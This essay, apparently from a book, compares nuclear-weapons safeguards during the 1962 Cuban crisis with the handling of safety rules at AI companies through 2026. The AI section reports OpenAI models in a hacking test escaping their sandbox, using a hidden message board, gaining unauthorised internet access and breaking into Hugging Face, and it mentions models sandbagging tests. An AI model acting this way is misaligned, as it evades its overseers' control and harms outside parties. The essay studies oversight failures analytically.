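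Rotblat's account of other people's motives needs some caution, because he wrote it forty years later and had spent much of that time campaigning against nuclear weapons. He also wrote that he could not guarantee he would act differently himself if the same situation arose again.

### Malmstrom and Vandenberg

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba and ordered a naval blockade of the island. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In its assessment, the Defense Department praised American forces for their "exemplary degree of professional competence and skill".

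The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan examined declassified documents and interviewed witnesses for *The Limits of Safety* (1993) to find out whether the nuclear forces deserved their reputation as a high-reliability organisation, and he found a less reassuring record.

One of Sagan's cases is Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which was preparing the first Minuteman missiles. Connor's *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* reports that Sagan found evidence that officers had bypassed the normal safety rules and given themselves "the independent ability to launch missiles immediately", without authorisation from Washington. Sagan also said that when investigators looked into this after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to hide it from higher authorities.

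The Air Force's own historian gives a compatible but more positive account. According to Hallsell (2022), in *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage*, the base had accepted the missiles before the manufacturer finished testing them, and nobody was sure they would work. The head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's long-range nuclear forces, ordered the base's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch them. Andrus's men had to "kluge the system", and the first missile went on alert on the afternoon of 27 October. Hallsell mentions neither bypassed safeguards nor altered evidence, so the claims about both depend on Sagan.

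If Sagan is right, the officers were trying to do what their superiors wanted. They had an urgent order to get the missiles ready, and the safeguards were an obstacle to carrying it out. They probably thought that a missile that could not fire was useless on the eve of a war. Khrushchev backed down less than 24 hours after the first missile was ready, ending the emergency that had seemed to justify the change.

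At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the danger came from going ahead with a planned missile test. An Atlas missile was ready for a test flight when the Cuban missile crisis began. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* (Toton and Scouras, 2019) recounts from Sagan's book that crews started fitting nuclear warheads to the missiles around it but kept this one for the test. They launched it over the Pacific as scheduled, at four in the morning on 26 October. Leaders in Washington were watching for launches from Cuba and did not know about the test.

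Soviet observers who knew of the warheads could have mistaken the test for an attack. Toton and Scouras say it is unknown whether the Soviet side noticed the launch. In *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), Michael Krepon adds that Moscow fortunately had no early-warning satellite then. He wonders whether the commander failed to see the connection or wanted to send the Kremlin a message. On the first explanation, nobody at Vandenberg broke a rule. They had approval from before the crisis, and nobody had the job of asking whether an ordinary test was still safe.

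Urgency also created more chances for something to go wrong. In October, Strategic Air Command raised its flights of nuclear-armed bombers from 12 a day to 66. That August, before the crisis, a navigational error had taken one such bomber to within 300 miles of Soviet airspace before a ground controller in Alaska noticed. Even if crews were just as careful during the crisis, more than five times as many flights would mean more than five times as many such errors.

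### People who waited

On the morning of 28 October, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* explains that the operators had been running a test tape of a simulated launch when a real satellite came over the horizon and confused them. The other radars meant for checking the report were not working. The crisis had also removed a safeguard against false alarms, because the unit that normally warned operators about satellites had moved to other duties.

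The air defence command put its forces on alert, but the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion before anyone took further action. Waiting was possible because the report was of only one missile, and a single explosion in Florida would not have destroyed America's ability to respond.

The officers of the Soviet submarine B-59 had less information and more reason to think that war had started. The submarine carried one nuclear torpedo, and American ships had been hunting it near Cuba. It surfaced on the night of 27 October because its batteries were flat. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade. By Arkhipov's account, aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres overhead, fired their cannon past the boat and blinded the men with searchlights.

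The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has used several witnesses' accounts to reconstruct what followed. Savitsky thought the Americans were attacking. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get down quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him. Nobody passed the captain's order to the officer in charge of the torpedo.

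Earlier accounts were simpler. In 2002 the Archive's director said that Arkhipov had "saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, and Krepon describes a vote among three officers in which Arkhipov refused. The Archive's later reconstruction contains no vote. Part of it comes from the commander of another submarine, who was not on board Arkhipov's, and the surviving crew members who confirmed the order did not see the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov never publicly described his own role. In a 1997 talk he said only that it "became clear" within a couple of minutes that nobody was attacking them.

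On this evidence, Arkhipov did calm the captain, but the delay on the stairs may have mattered as much. He relied more on noticing that the emergency was not what it seemed than on a written rule. It helped that he was senior enough for Savitsky to listen and was standing where he could see the American signals.

A more dramatic story of refusal comes from Okinawa, and it may not be true. John Bordne, a former Air Force missile mechanic, says that on 28 October his crew received a coded order to launch nuclear missiles. He says his captain doubted the order and sent two armed men to stop another crew from obeying it, and that a nervous major then cancelled the order. In Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch*, six airmen who served at the missile sites at the time disputed this. One of them, whose team checked the work of launch crews, was sure investigators would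 have questioned him about any such event. Air Force historians found no record of it.

Bordne says that his critics were not on duty or are jealous. The captain is dead. The Japanese reporter who first published the claim said that another crew member had confirmed it, but that man told Stars and Stripes he had known nothing of a launch order until Bordne told him decades later. Sagan pointed out that a gap in the records would not disprove the story, since organisations sometimes hide embarrassing events. That is a reason to keep looking, but the story should not count as a case of people resisting an order to launch until someone finds better evidence.

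### Always and never

A country that relies on nuclear weapons wants them to work every time its leaders order their use, and never at any other time. These aims conflict because every safeguard is one more thing that can fail when the order is real. Suppose each safeguard has a 1 per cent chance of blocking a genuine order and a 10 per cent chance of letting an unauthorised use through. If a weapon has n independent safeguards, then

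chance of blocking a genuine order = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

chance of letting misuse through = 0.1ⁿ

With one safeguard, the chances are 1 and 10 per cent; with two, about 2 and 1 per cent; and with three, about 3 and 0.1 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show why adding a safeguard can be worthwhile and why an officer whose only job is to have weapons ready would resist each one.

Safeguards are seldom fully independent. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. The crash defeated five of the six safety devices on one bomb, operating several of them at once. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for much of American weapons safety, concluded in a report released by the National Security Archive (2022) that a single switch in the "safe" position had prevented the detonation.

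People can also fail together. A whole crew could do so if they all believed that war had begun, or if they were ordered from above to get the missiles ready no matter what. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that something defeats every safeguard at once, and that otherwise each of n safeguards fails independently 10 per cent of the time. The chance of letting misuse through is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ. That is about 6 per cent with two safeguards and 5.1 per cent with three, so the third adds very little.

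In October 1961 Sandia's engineers recommended that no one should have access to a weapon alone. This two-person rule guards against someone who is disturbed, disloyal or mistaken, because a colleague has to take part or at least watch. Engineers also developed a separate switch for bombers, so that a second crew member had to confirm the intent to release a bomb. But the rule depends on the second person being willing to refuse, and two frightened people in the same bunker may agree with each other.

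The engineers also proposed coded locks, which do not depend on the crew's judgment because the weapon will not work until someone enters a number that the crew may not have. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered such locks for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. His order is in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), along with a memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed several possible aims for the locks, including stopping American or allied troops from using the weapons without authority "under conditions of high tension or actual military combat". He thus expected that an emergency might make loyal soldiers less reliable.

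Wiesner also addressed the worry that a locked weapon would be useless if the code never arrived. He replied that a commander who could receive an order to fire could receive a number by the same route. Any level of command could hold the codes. If necessary, higher authorities could release them to American officers in the field, who would then be as ready to fire as before. The locks were also cheap. Wiesner estimated that the full programme would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

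Many officers disliked such devices. When Sandia's staff described one safety mechanism as a "goofproofer", Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof-off" personnel. For some weapons on ships, the Navy accepted a removable part that the local commander kept until it was time to fire. A similar arrangement for submarine missiles was unacceptable because it would have slowed their launch.

The coded locks came too late for the Cuban crisis, since even the smallest version of the programme would have taken until June 1963. Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom, and officials were still putting off a decision about those in August 1963 (US Department of Defense, *Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, later claimed that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' launch code to eight zeros, which would have made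 it useless as a safeguard. The Air Force denied ever using such a code to enable a Minuteman, and Bellovin (2004) argued in *The secret code is 00000000* that Blair had confused locks inside weapons with controls on the launching equipment. Even if Blair was wrong, a code protects a weapon only if the people who want it ready at all times cannot choose a trivial one.

### Which rules held

The surviving record probably understates how often people broke rules. The Soviet submarine commanders kept the events on B-59 quiet for decades, and Sagan found signs of a cover-up at Malmstrom. Historians who search for close calls can make the opposite error by giving a few bad moments more weight than thousands of uneventful shifts. Toton and Scouras note that nobody has estimated the probability that the incidents they describe would lead to war.

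In the Manhattan Project, rules held best when a breach would show up quickly or waste something the project needed. A swab could reveal plutonium dust the same day, and spilled plutonium delayed the bomb. Contaminated rivers and later cancers neither showed up quickly nor wasted anything the project needed. The repeated game between the two safety teams predicted this pattern. Fear of Germany may have made this worse, but Warren's reasoning would also suit a peacetime factory owner who wanted to save money.

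During the missile crisis, it mattered more who controlled the safeguard. The officers at Malmstrom who had orders to ready the missiles could also alter the controls that prevented an unauthorised launch. Andrus later said, as praise, that his years in Strategic Air Command had convinced him that professional airmen could outsmart any weapon system yet invented. On B-59, the captain believed that war had begun, but that was not enough to launch the torpedo, because other men had to receive and carry out his order, and Arkhipov had seen something that contradicted the captain's belief.

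The coded locks built that separation into the weapon. A crew convinced that war had started would still need the code from someone at another headquarters, who might have better information or at least be under less direct attack. The weak point was Wiesner's provision for giving the codes to officers in the field if circumstances demanded it. Leaders would feel the most pressure to release the codes in a crisis like October 1962, when the locks were most needed.

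## AI companies whose staff expect a catastrophe: the record to December 2026

In an AI company, the people under pressure to go ahead also write the safety rules, much as the officers at Malmstrom could alter their own launch controls. There is no equivalent of launch codes held at another headquarters. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, can each rewrite their own frontier safety policy, the published rules on which dangers the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them.

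Unlike the Thiokol managers who believed in 1986 that NASA's Challenger was safe to launch, many people who build advanced AI say openly that their own work could end in disaster. If fear of their own product makes people careful, AI companies should be unusually resistant to pressure to move quickly.

### What the staff believe

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement of July 2026, kept gaining signatures after it came out. The blogger thezvi counted 1,224 a day later (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), and Fist and Khan put the number above 1,300 (*Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*).

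People could sign the statement without being very alarmed. It asks the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development, and thezvi points out that it does not call for a slowdown now. He admires the drafters for not spelling out the worst dangers, because people could then sign without endorsing any particular view of them. OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the statement from their official accounts, according to Fist and Khan, so many of the signatories were agreeing with their employer. The signatures are good evidence of worry about how fast AI research is speeding up, but they don't show that all 1,300 signatories expect a catastrophe.

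The statement may have mattered more for what colleagues learned about each other. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, explained in *Pacing the Frontier* that he signed because it helps to establish "common knowledge" of a possible need for coordination. In Bicchieri's terms, this strengthens a normative expectation, since staff who privately wanted more caution could now see how many others did too. It does not strengthen the empirical expectation, because the list of names did not show that any company had slowed down.

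Staff made blunter statements in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". A New York Times article republished by The Irish Times describes the reaction inside the companies. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public" and called it a good thing. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone, and Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to slow down. Six employees told The New York Times that staff were urging top executives to pause development.

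By November, a few influential people feared a disaster within months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself. He saw a reasonable chance that, within six months, a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. The magazine calls this an outlier. Even the people who fear AI most usually think such extreme risks are a few years away.

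Much of the new alarm came from a report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. After four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was improving its models very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly with the help of AI. Anthropic had the most important evidence redacted because it might help competitors, so outsiders who were frightened by the estimate and those who doubted it had to argue without the main data.

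The people quoted in these accounts chose to speak, so they may be more worried than their colleagues. The New York Times relied on a dozen employees, and several of its most striking quotations come from safety researchers, who may well have chosen that work because they were already worried. Connor Leahy, whose organisation ControlAI lobbies for regulation, thinks concern used to be under-reported because people kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist. The record shows that many staff, some of them very senior, expect serious danger, but not what share of the workforce they make up.

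How soon staff expect the catastrophe also matters. A 10 per cent chance over ten years is about 0.02 per cent a week, which is too small to have much effect on cooperation in the repeated game between the two safety teams. If safety rules weaken in these companies, despair is probably not the reason. The lesser-evil argument is a better candidate, because it requires only the belief that a careless rival is close behind.

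### Promises that became weaker

Complaints about eroding standards predate the present alarm. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Barkett and colleagues group him with Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who also left OpenAI, and read several of these departing employees as describing standards that eroded as successive releases did no visible harm.

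People who resign in protest give one side of the story. Leike's statement shows that a well-placed insider thought the norm had weakened, but it is weaker evidence of why. He later joined Anthropic and signed the 2026 statement while working there, but OpenAI had lost a senior colleague who was willing to object.

Written policies are easier to check, since anyone can compare one version with the next. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, under which it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm beforehand that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

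This clause makes sense for some dangers. If a criminal can get hacking help from a rival's model, then refusing to help him protects fewer people than it used to. The reasoning fails for dangers that arise inside the company. A model that escapes from a test at OpenAI does the same damage whether or not a rival's model has also escaped. Like hospitals' crisis standards, the clause sets its conditions in advance, but OpenAI decides whether they have been met.

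Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rolled back a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had committed to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. The company based its new policy on the lesser-evil argument that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the world could end up less safe.

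Nobody hid this change, and there is a serious argument for it. A company that keeps a promise to stop alone gives up a lot, and the danger may hardly fall if its rivals carry on. But a promise to stop only if everyone else does commits a company to very little. The software blog Tech Trenches argued in *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic would never have to keep its pledge to slow down if every rival did, because one of them never will.

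Both companies still say they would stop under some conditions. OpenAI has pledged to slow or stop work on systems it finds it cannot safeguard. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a November essay that the company would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out, or why anyone should expect him to stop once he had. Amodei also wrote in his essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

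### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The models got out of their sandbox, a set of isolated computers, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For safety norms, what the staff did with the warnings they had matters more than the models' behaviour, which has attracted most of the attention.

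OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report say that in May, models in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal server meant only to supply software packages. Late that month, an internal team noticed some of the messages and also noticed that the models had internet access they were not supposed to have.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. According to OpenAI's technical report, the responders traced it to models using the server as a message board and a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

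A week later the models' activity crashed the server. The leaders who dealt with the crash did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Their staff closed the security holes they had found and rebuilt the server, which wiped the board as a side effect, and testing resumed on 7 July. The next day the models were back on the internet with a new message board. They broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, and connected the activity to the attack the next day.

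Much of this resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA. At OpenAI, the people who had seen the messages in May and June were not the people who decided in July that testing could resume.

The decision on 27 June is harder to attribute to structural secrecy, because the responders had the right explanation available. They had found models doing something unauthorised that had not yet caused any obvious damage. Barkett and colleagues describe a similar habit at Three Mile Island before the nuclear accident of 1979, where operators dealt with small anomalies informally because no organisation can treat every anomaly as a potential crisis. OpenAI's staff may have had the same reason, and they may also have worried about delay or misjudged what they saw. The company has not published their reasoning, and *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary, criticises it for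 this.

OpenAI also had monitors that would probably have caught the problem. They read the models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but OpenAI had concentrated them on the work it considered riskiest, such as its main training runs and the coding agents its own staff used, and did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

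The models under test also lacked the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. This was partly deliberate, to find out what the models could do unrestrained. Such a test depends heavily on its sandbox. OpenAI had checked the sandbox and expected it to hold, but the models got out by combining previously unknown flaws.

Finally, responsibility was unclear. The company now plans to specify which warnings staff must pass on, which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Under a new rule already in force, responders to a very serious alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The burden of proof therefore falls on anyone who wants to carry on, unlike on the evening before Challenger's launch. Whether the rule would have stopped the run on 27 June depends on how the alert was graded.

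The new monitoring uses a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the amount at roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored work uses. Managers with a deadline will be tempted to cut the monitoring back if a year passes without an alarm.

OpenAI had people who worried about AI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written in 2023 that the technology could "cause grievous harm to the world", and the chief scientist signed the employees' statement within days of the company discovering the break-in. But a general fear of AI doesn't help the person on call recognise which alarm is important. The company has to turn that fear into a rule about what to do when a model is found somewhere it should not be.

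### Work that the companies held back

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it first suspended all use of its most advanced models on research computers where they could run code or reach the internet, then let the work resume in stages. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its results, on the newest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

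In the meantime, OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the break-in, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework. The company slowed Astra's release. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, and the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety. The rule therefore had some effect even when following it meant slowing a release. OpenAI did not cite its clause about rivals in either August announcement.

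OpenAI's explanations do not quite agree. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Elsewhere it wrote that it had paused training after the incident to act on its pledge to slow or stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July, a week before the finding about Astra, that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. If he meant the same pause, it was triggered by the breach rather than the written threshold.

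OpenAI also had money at stake. Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026) points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its handling of the affair would probably influence the price. Writing on this subject usually treats commercial pressure as a reason to hurry, but after a public accident it can also be a reason to look careful.

Anthropic saw no need to follow, saying in August that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The following month, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. The timing suggests that the protest had some influence, though Amodei may have begun the 3,800-word essay before the resignation. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon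 Musk backed the call. Altman had told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, a more limited offer than slowing down alone. Two people told the New York Times that the companies also feared antitrust trouble if they agreed on a pause among themselves.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay did not depend on anyone else. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided these models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January, according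 to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that the company alone decides when the safety work is good enough. It also found that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in the prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, which said the company had recently put off a pretraining run "for more than a month" to guard against theft of the model. The blog accepts that something was really postponed, since a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing new products, including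 two models ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement, although their addition to a stock index may explain part of the rise.

The delay may also have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, reports the group's estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In the group's model, the six-week delay pushes dangerous capabilities back by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Other research continues while the training run is delayed.

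The 14-day wait looks more important, provided Anthropic keeps to it for as long as AI is speeding up its own development. In the model, full automation of AI research would then come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. If such a rule applied to every improvement from January 2027, full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and automation of nearly all office work three and a half to five months later.

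Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is measuring how much Anthropic gives up, while Lifland is measuring how much later the danger arrives. Amodei's measure is better for judging whether safety norms survive urgency, because a rule tests commitment only when following it requires a sacrifice. Neither measure shows whether the delay will achieve its purpose, which was to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, and on that view the delay is far too small by either measure.

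Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months by doing so. Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause in February. Its written rule became looser just as its practice with one model became stricter, so its policy or its releases alone would give an incomplete picture of the company.

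### Drift or learning?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies have all the conditions that led to the normalisation of deviance elsewhere. Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to wait. Each uneventful release makes the next seem safe, even though the next model is more capable and may fail in new ways. Safety researchers and the people who decide on releases work in different parts of the company and have different information.

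Oversight is also weak. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the American regulator before the plane's two crashes in 2018 and 2019. AI companies do even more of their own oversight, since they define the tests, run them and enforce the results.

The Hugging Face incident fits part of this account. Knowledge of the message board did not reach the people who needed it, and weeks without visible harm may have falsely reassured those who made the decision on 27 June. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that a deadline influenced that decision, so the role of competition remains a guess.

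Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have no "smoking gun", because the full record of an organisation's drift becomes available only after a disaster. Resignations and weakened policies could be signs of drift, or of an organisation learning under difficult conditions. People can measure a burned O-ring, but they often cannot tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal.

They also concede that AI companies are far more aware of the danger than NASA or Boeing were. They think awareness is not enough if the organisation stays the same, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify.

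To tell drift from learning, Barkett and colleagues propose looking at which events come before policy changes and how the policies change. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information, and the thresholds for action should become more precise or stricter. If they are drifting, revisions should follow competitive events, the language should become more permissive, and clauses about rivals should become more entrenched. Barkett and colleagues have not run this test. The table is a rough first attempt at it, using the changes described above.

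| Change | Direction | Reason the company gave | Points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds its clause on rivals, April 2025 | Looser | A rival may release a risky system without safeguards | Competition |
| Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause, February 2026 | Looser | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Competition |
| OpenAI pauses training and extends monitoring, July and August 2026 | Stricter | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability | Safety findings |
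| Anthropic delays pretraining, announced November 2026 | Stricter | A higher standard, with no incident behind it | Unclear |
| Anthropic adopts the 14-day wait, November 2026 | Stricter | An experiment in slowing down | Unclear |

The companies loosened their rules because of rivals, and OpenAI tightened its rules because of what it had found out about its own models. In this small sample both processes are at work, but on different kinds of rule. The looser rules are promises about a future emergency, while the stricter ones mostly govern work that was under way at the time. Staff can therefore be quite careful with the model they are working on at a company that has made it easier to carry on later.

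Five changes at two companies are far too few to settle the matter, and they are the well-known ones. Adding more would help less than one might expect, because competitive events are now so frequent. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for misaligned AI at OpenAI, expects models with significantly more serious consequences every couple of weeks at the current pace. Suppose that rivals' releases come at random, once every 14 days on average. The chance that at least one falls in the 30 days before any given policy change is then

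1 − e^(−30/14) ≈ 0.88

So even if companies ignored their rivals, nearly nine in ten changes would follow a rival's release within a month. Safety incidents have become common too. Dates alone can't separate the two explanations, so the remaining evidence is the reasons the companies give.

Companies' stated reasons for tightening their rules deserve less trust than the reasons OpenAI and Anthropic gave for loosening theirs. A company that tightens its rules would like people to think it acted on principle, even if it was following legal or financial advice. OpenAI and Anthropic openly cited their competitors, and that explanation is easier to believe because it is unflattering.

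Even so, a change made because of competition is not always drift. NASA's engineers drifted without noticing, whereas Anthropic made one deliberate change and published an argument for it. The proposed test would count Anthropic's change as drift, although it looks more like a conscious decision that the old rule would do more harm than good. Showing engineers how far their standard has drifted may shock them into stopping, but executives who knowingly changed a standard, and think they had good reasons, will want to see their rivals change first.

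Competition can also make rules stricter. Amodei describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, worried employees have a kind of power that the engineers at Thiokol lacked, because several firms want to hire them. When Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a new group for concerned AI staff in September, she encouraged those who stayed in their jobs to ask how to use their leverage.

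The strongest evidence of whether a company keeps its safety norms would come from a case in which a safety finding gave it reason to delay and a rival's progress gave it reason to go ahead. Anthropic may face such a case in January 2027. If a competitor releases a much stronger model over the winter and Anthropic still judges its own security inadequate, it will have to choose between following the standard it announced and keeping up with its competitors. Outsiders would learn a good deal from that choice, provided they could find out what the company's own tests had shown.

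## Which arrangements keep safety rules in force under urgency

A company that writes its own safety rules can also rewrite them, and it has most reason to do so when a rival is close behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened promises on those grounds. Stricter wording would not have helped much, since the same executives could have withdrawn it too. Whether an organisation can bind itself depends more on who else must agree before it breaks a rule, and on how soon they find out if it does.

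### The flight deck

In the 1980s a group of researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work under time pressure but rarely have a serious accident, which they called high-reliability organisations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) names three: the managers of a Californian electricity grid, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. The carriers were the hardest to explain. Jets take off and land on a short, moving deck, close to fuel and live bombs. Many of the crew are about twenty years old, and almost all of the crew leave within about forty months.

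An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but events on deck move too fast for sailors to consult their superiors, so even the lowest-ranked sailor has the authority and the obligation to suspend flight operations when he sees a danger. His superiors may criticise his judgement later, but they do not penalise him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him publicly if he was right. Public praise shows everyone else on deck that their colleagues approve of stopping, which gives them the normative expectation that a social norm needs.

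Karl Weick, who wrote about the Mann Gulch fire, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe and others on what high reliability organisations have in common. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) lists the five hallmarks of these organisations. Their members are preoccupied with failure, distrust simple explanations, watch the actual work closely, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to experience. In a crisis, decisions are supposed to move to the front-line staff who know most. Staw and colleagues, by contrast, expect control to move up when an organisation is threatened.

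The habit takes constant practice. Rochlin and colleagues followed one carrier whose training the Navy had shortened by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and they managed it, but with visibly higher risks to people and equipment. An organisation in a hurry will also be tempted to shorten training.

A culture of reliability can be lost within hours, according to APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia. Its example is the USS Greeneville, a submarine that sank a Japanese training ship in 2001. The sonar operator and a control technician did not question their commander's actions, although their job descriptions required them to.

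### Why a carrier is a special case

Leveson and colleagues, who come mostly from engineering, doubt that other organisations can copy the practices of a carrier's flight deck. The researchers who studied the carriers chose organisations with good safety records and then looked at their habits, which cannot show that the habits produced the records. They also watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights in bad weather without serious consequences. In a war he would have to weigh safety against the battle. The carriers' technology was stable and well understood, which is rarely true of a company that competes by inventing things. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies covered parts of larger organisations, such as a carrier's flight operations rather than the whole ship.

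They also object that stopping a landing is simpler on an aircraft carrier than at a busy airport. A sailor on deck can call off a landing but can't order one. The pilot then flies round again over a mostly empty sea, so stopping is nearly always safe and the sailor needs no wider knowledge to do it. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may cross the path of an aircraft taking off from another runway.

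Much of the dispute about pausing AI work is over whether stopping is safe, as on the empty sea, or dangerous, as at the busy airport. Hardly anyone would deny that it is safe to stop a test when a model misbehaves. But people who accept the lesser-evil argument think that halting a whole research programme is dangerous, because it lets a careless rival get ahead. A right to stop should therefore be much easier to keep in force for a single test or release than for a whole programme.

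Flight crews also learn from small errors within seconds, many times a day, but AI developers may not be able to learn this way about the outcomes they fear most. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that some of the possible harms are irreversible or global, so nobody could learn gradually by experiencing them.

The difference in experience is easy to underestimate. Suppose an organisation has done something n times without a disaster. The highest risk per attempt that would still produce such a clean record one time in twenty is

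r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 10,000 safe landings, r is about 0.03 per cent. After 12 safe releases of an AI model it is 22 per cent, so the clean record rules out very little. Even that figure assumes that the next release will resemble the earlier ones, which is doubtful when each model is more capable than the last.

AI companies get some warnings, and the Hugging Face incident was a large one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a study of how outsiders could assess AI companies, treats near misses as early signs of failures that later do serious harm. But people learn only about similar failures from a near miss. If a model deliberately did badly on tests to hide its abilities, nobody would see anything go wrong.

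An organisation that cannot learn enough from its errors has to rely more on formal arrangements. Five of them are authority to stop work, a burden of proof on those who want to proceed, written exceptions, protected dissent and outside inspection.

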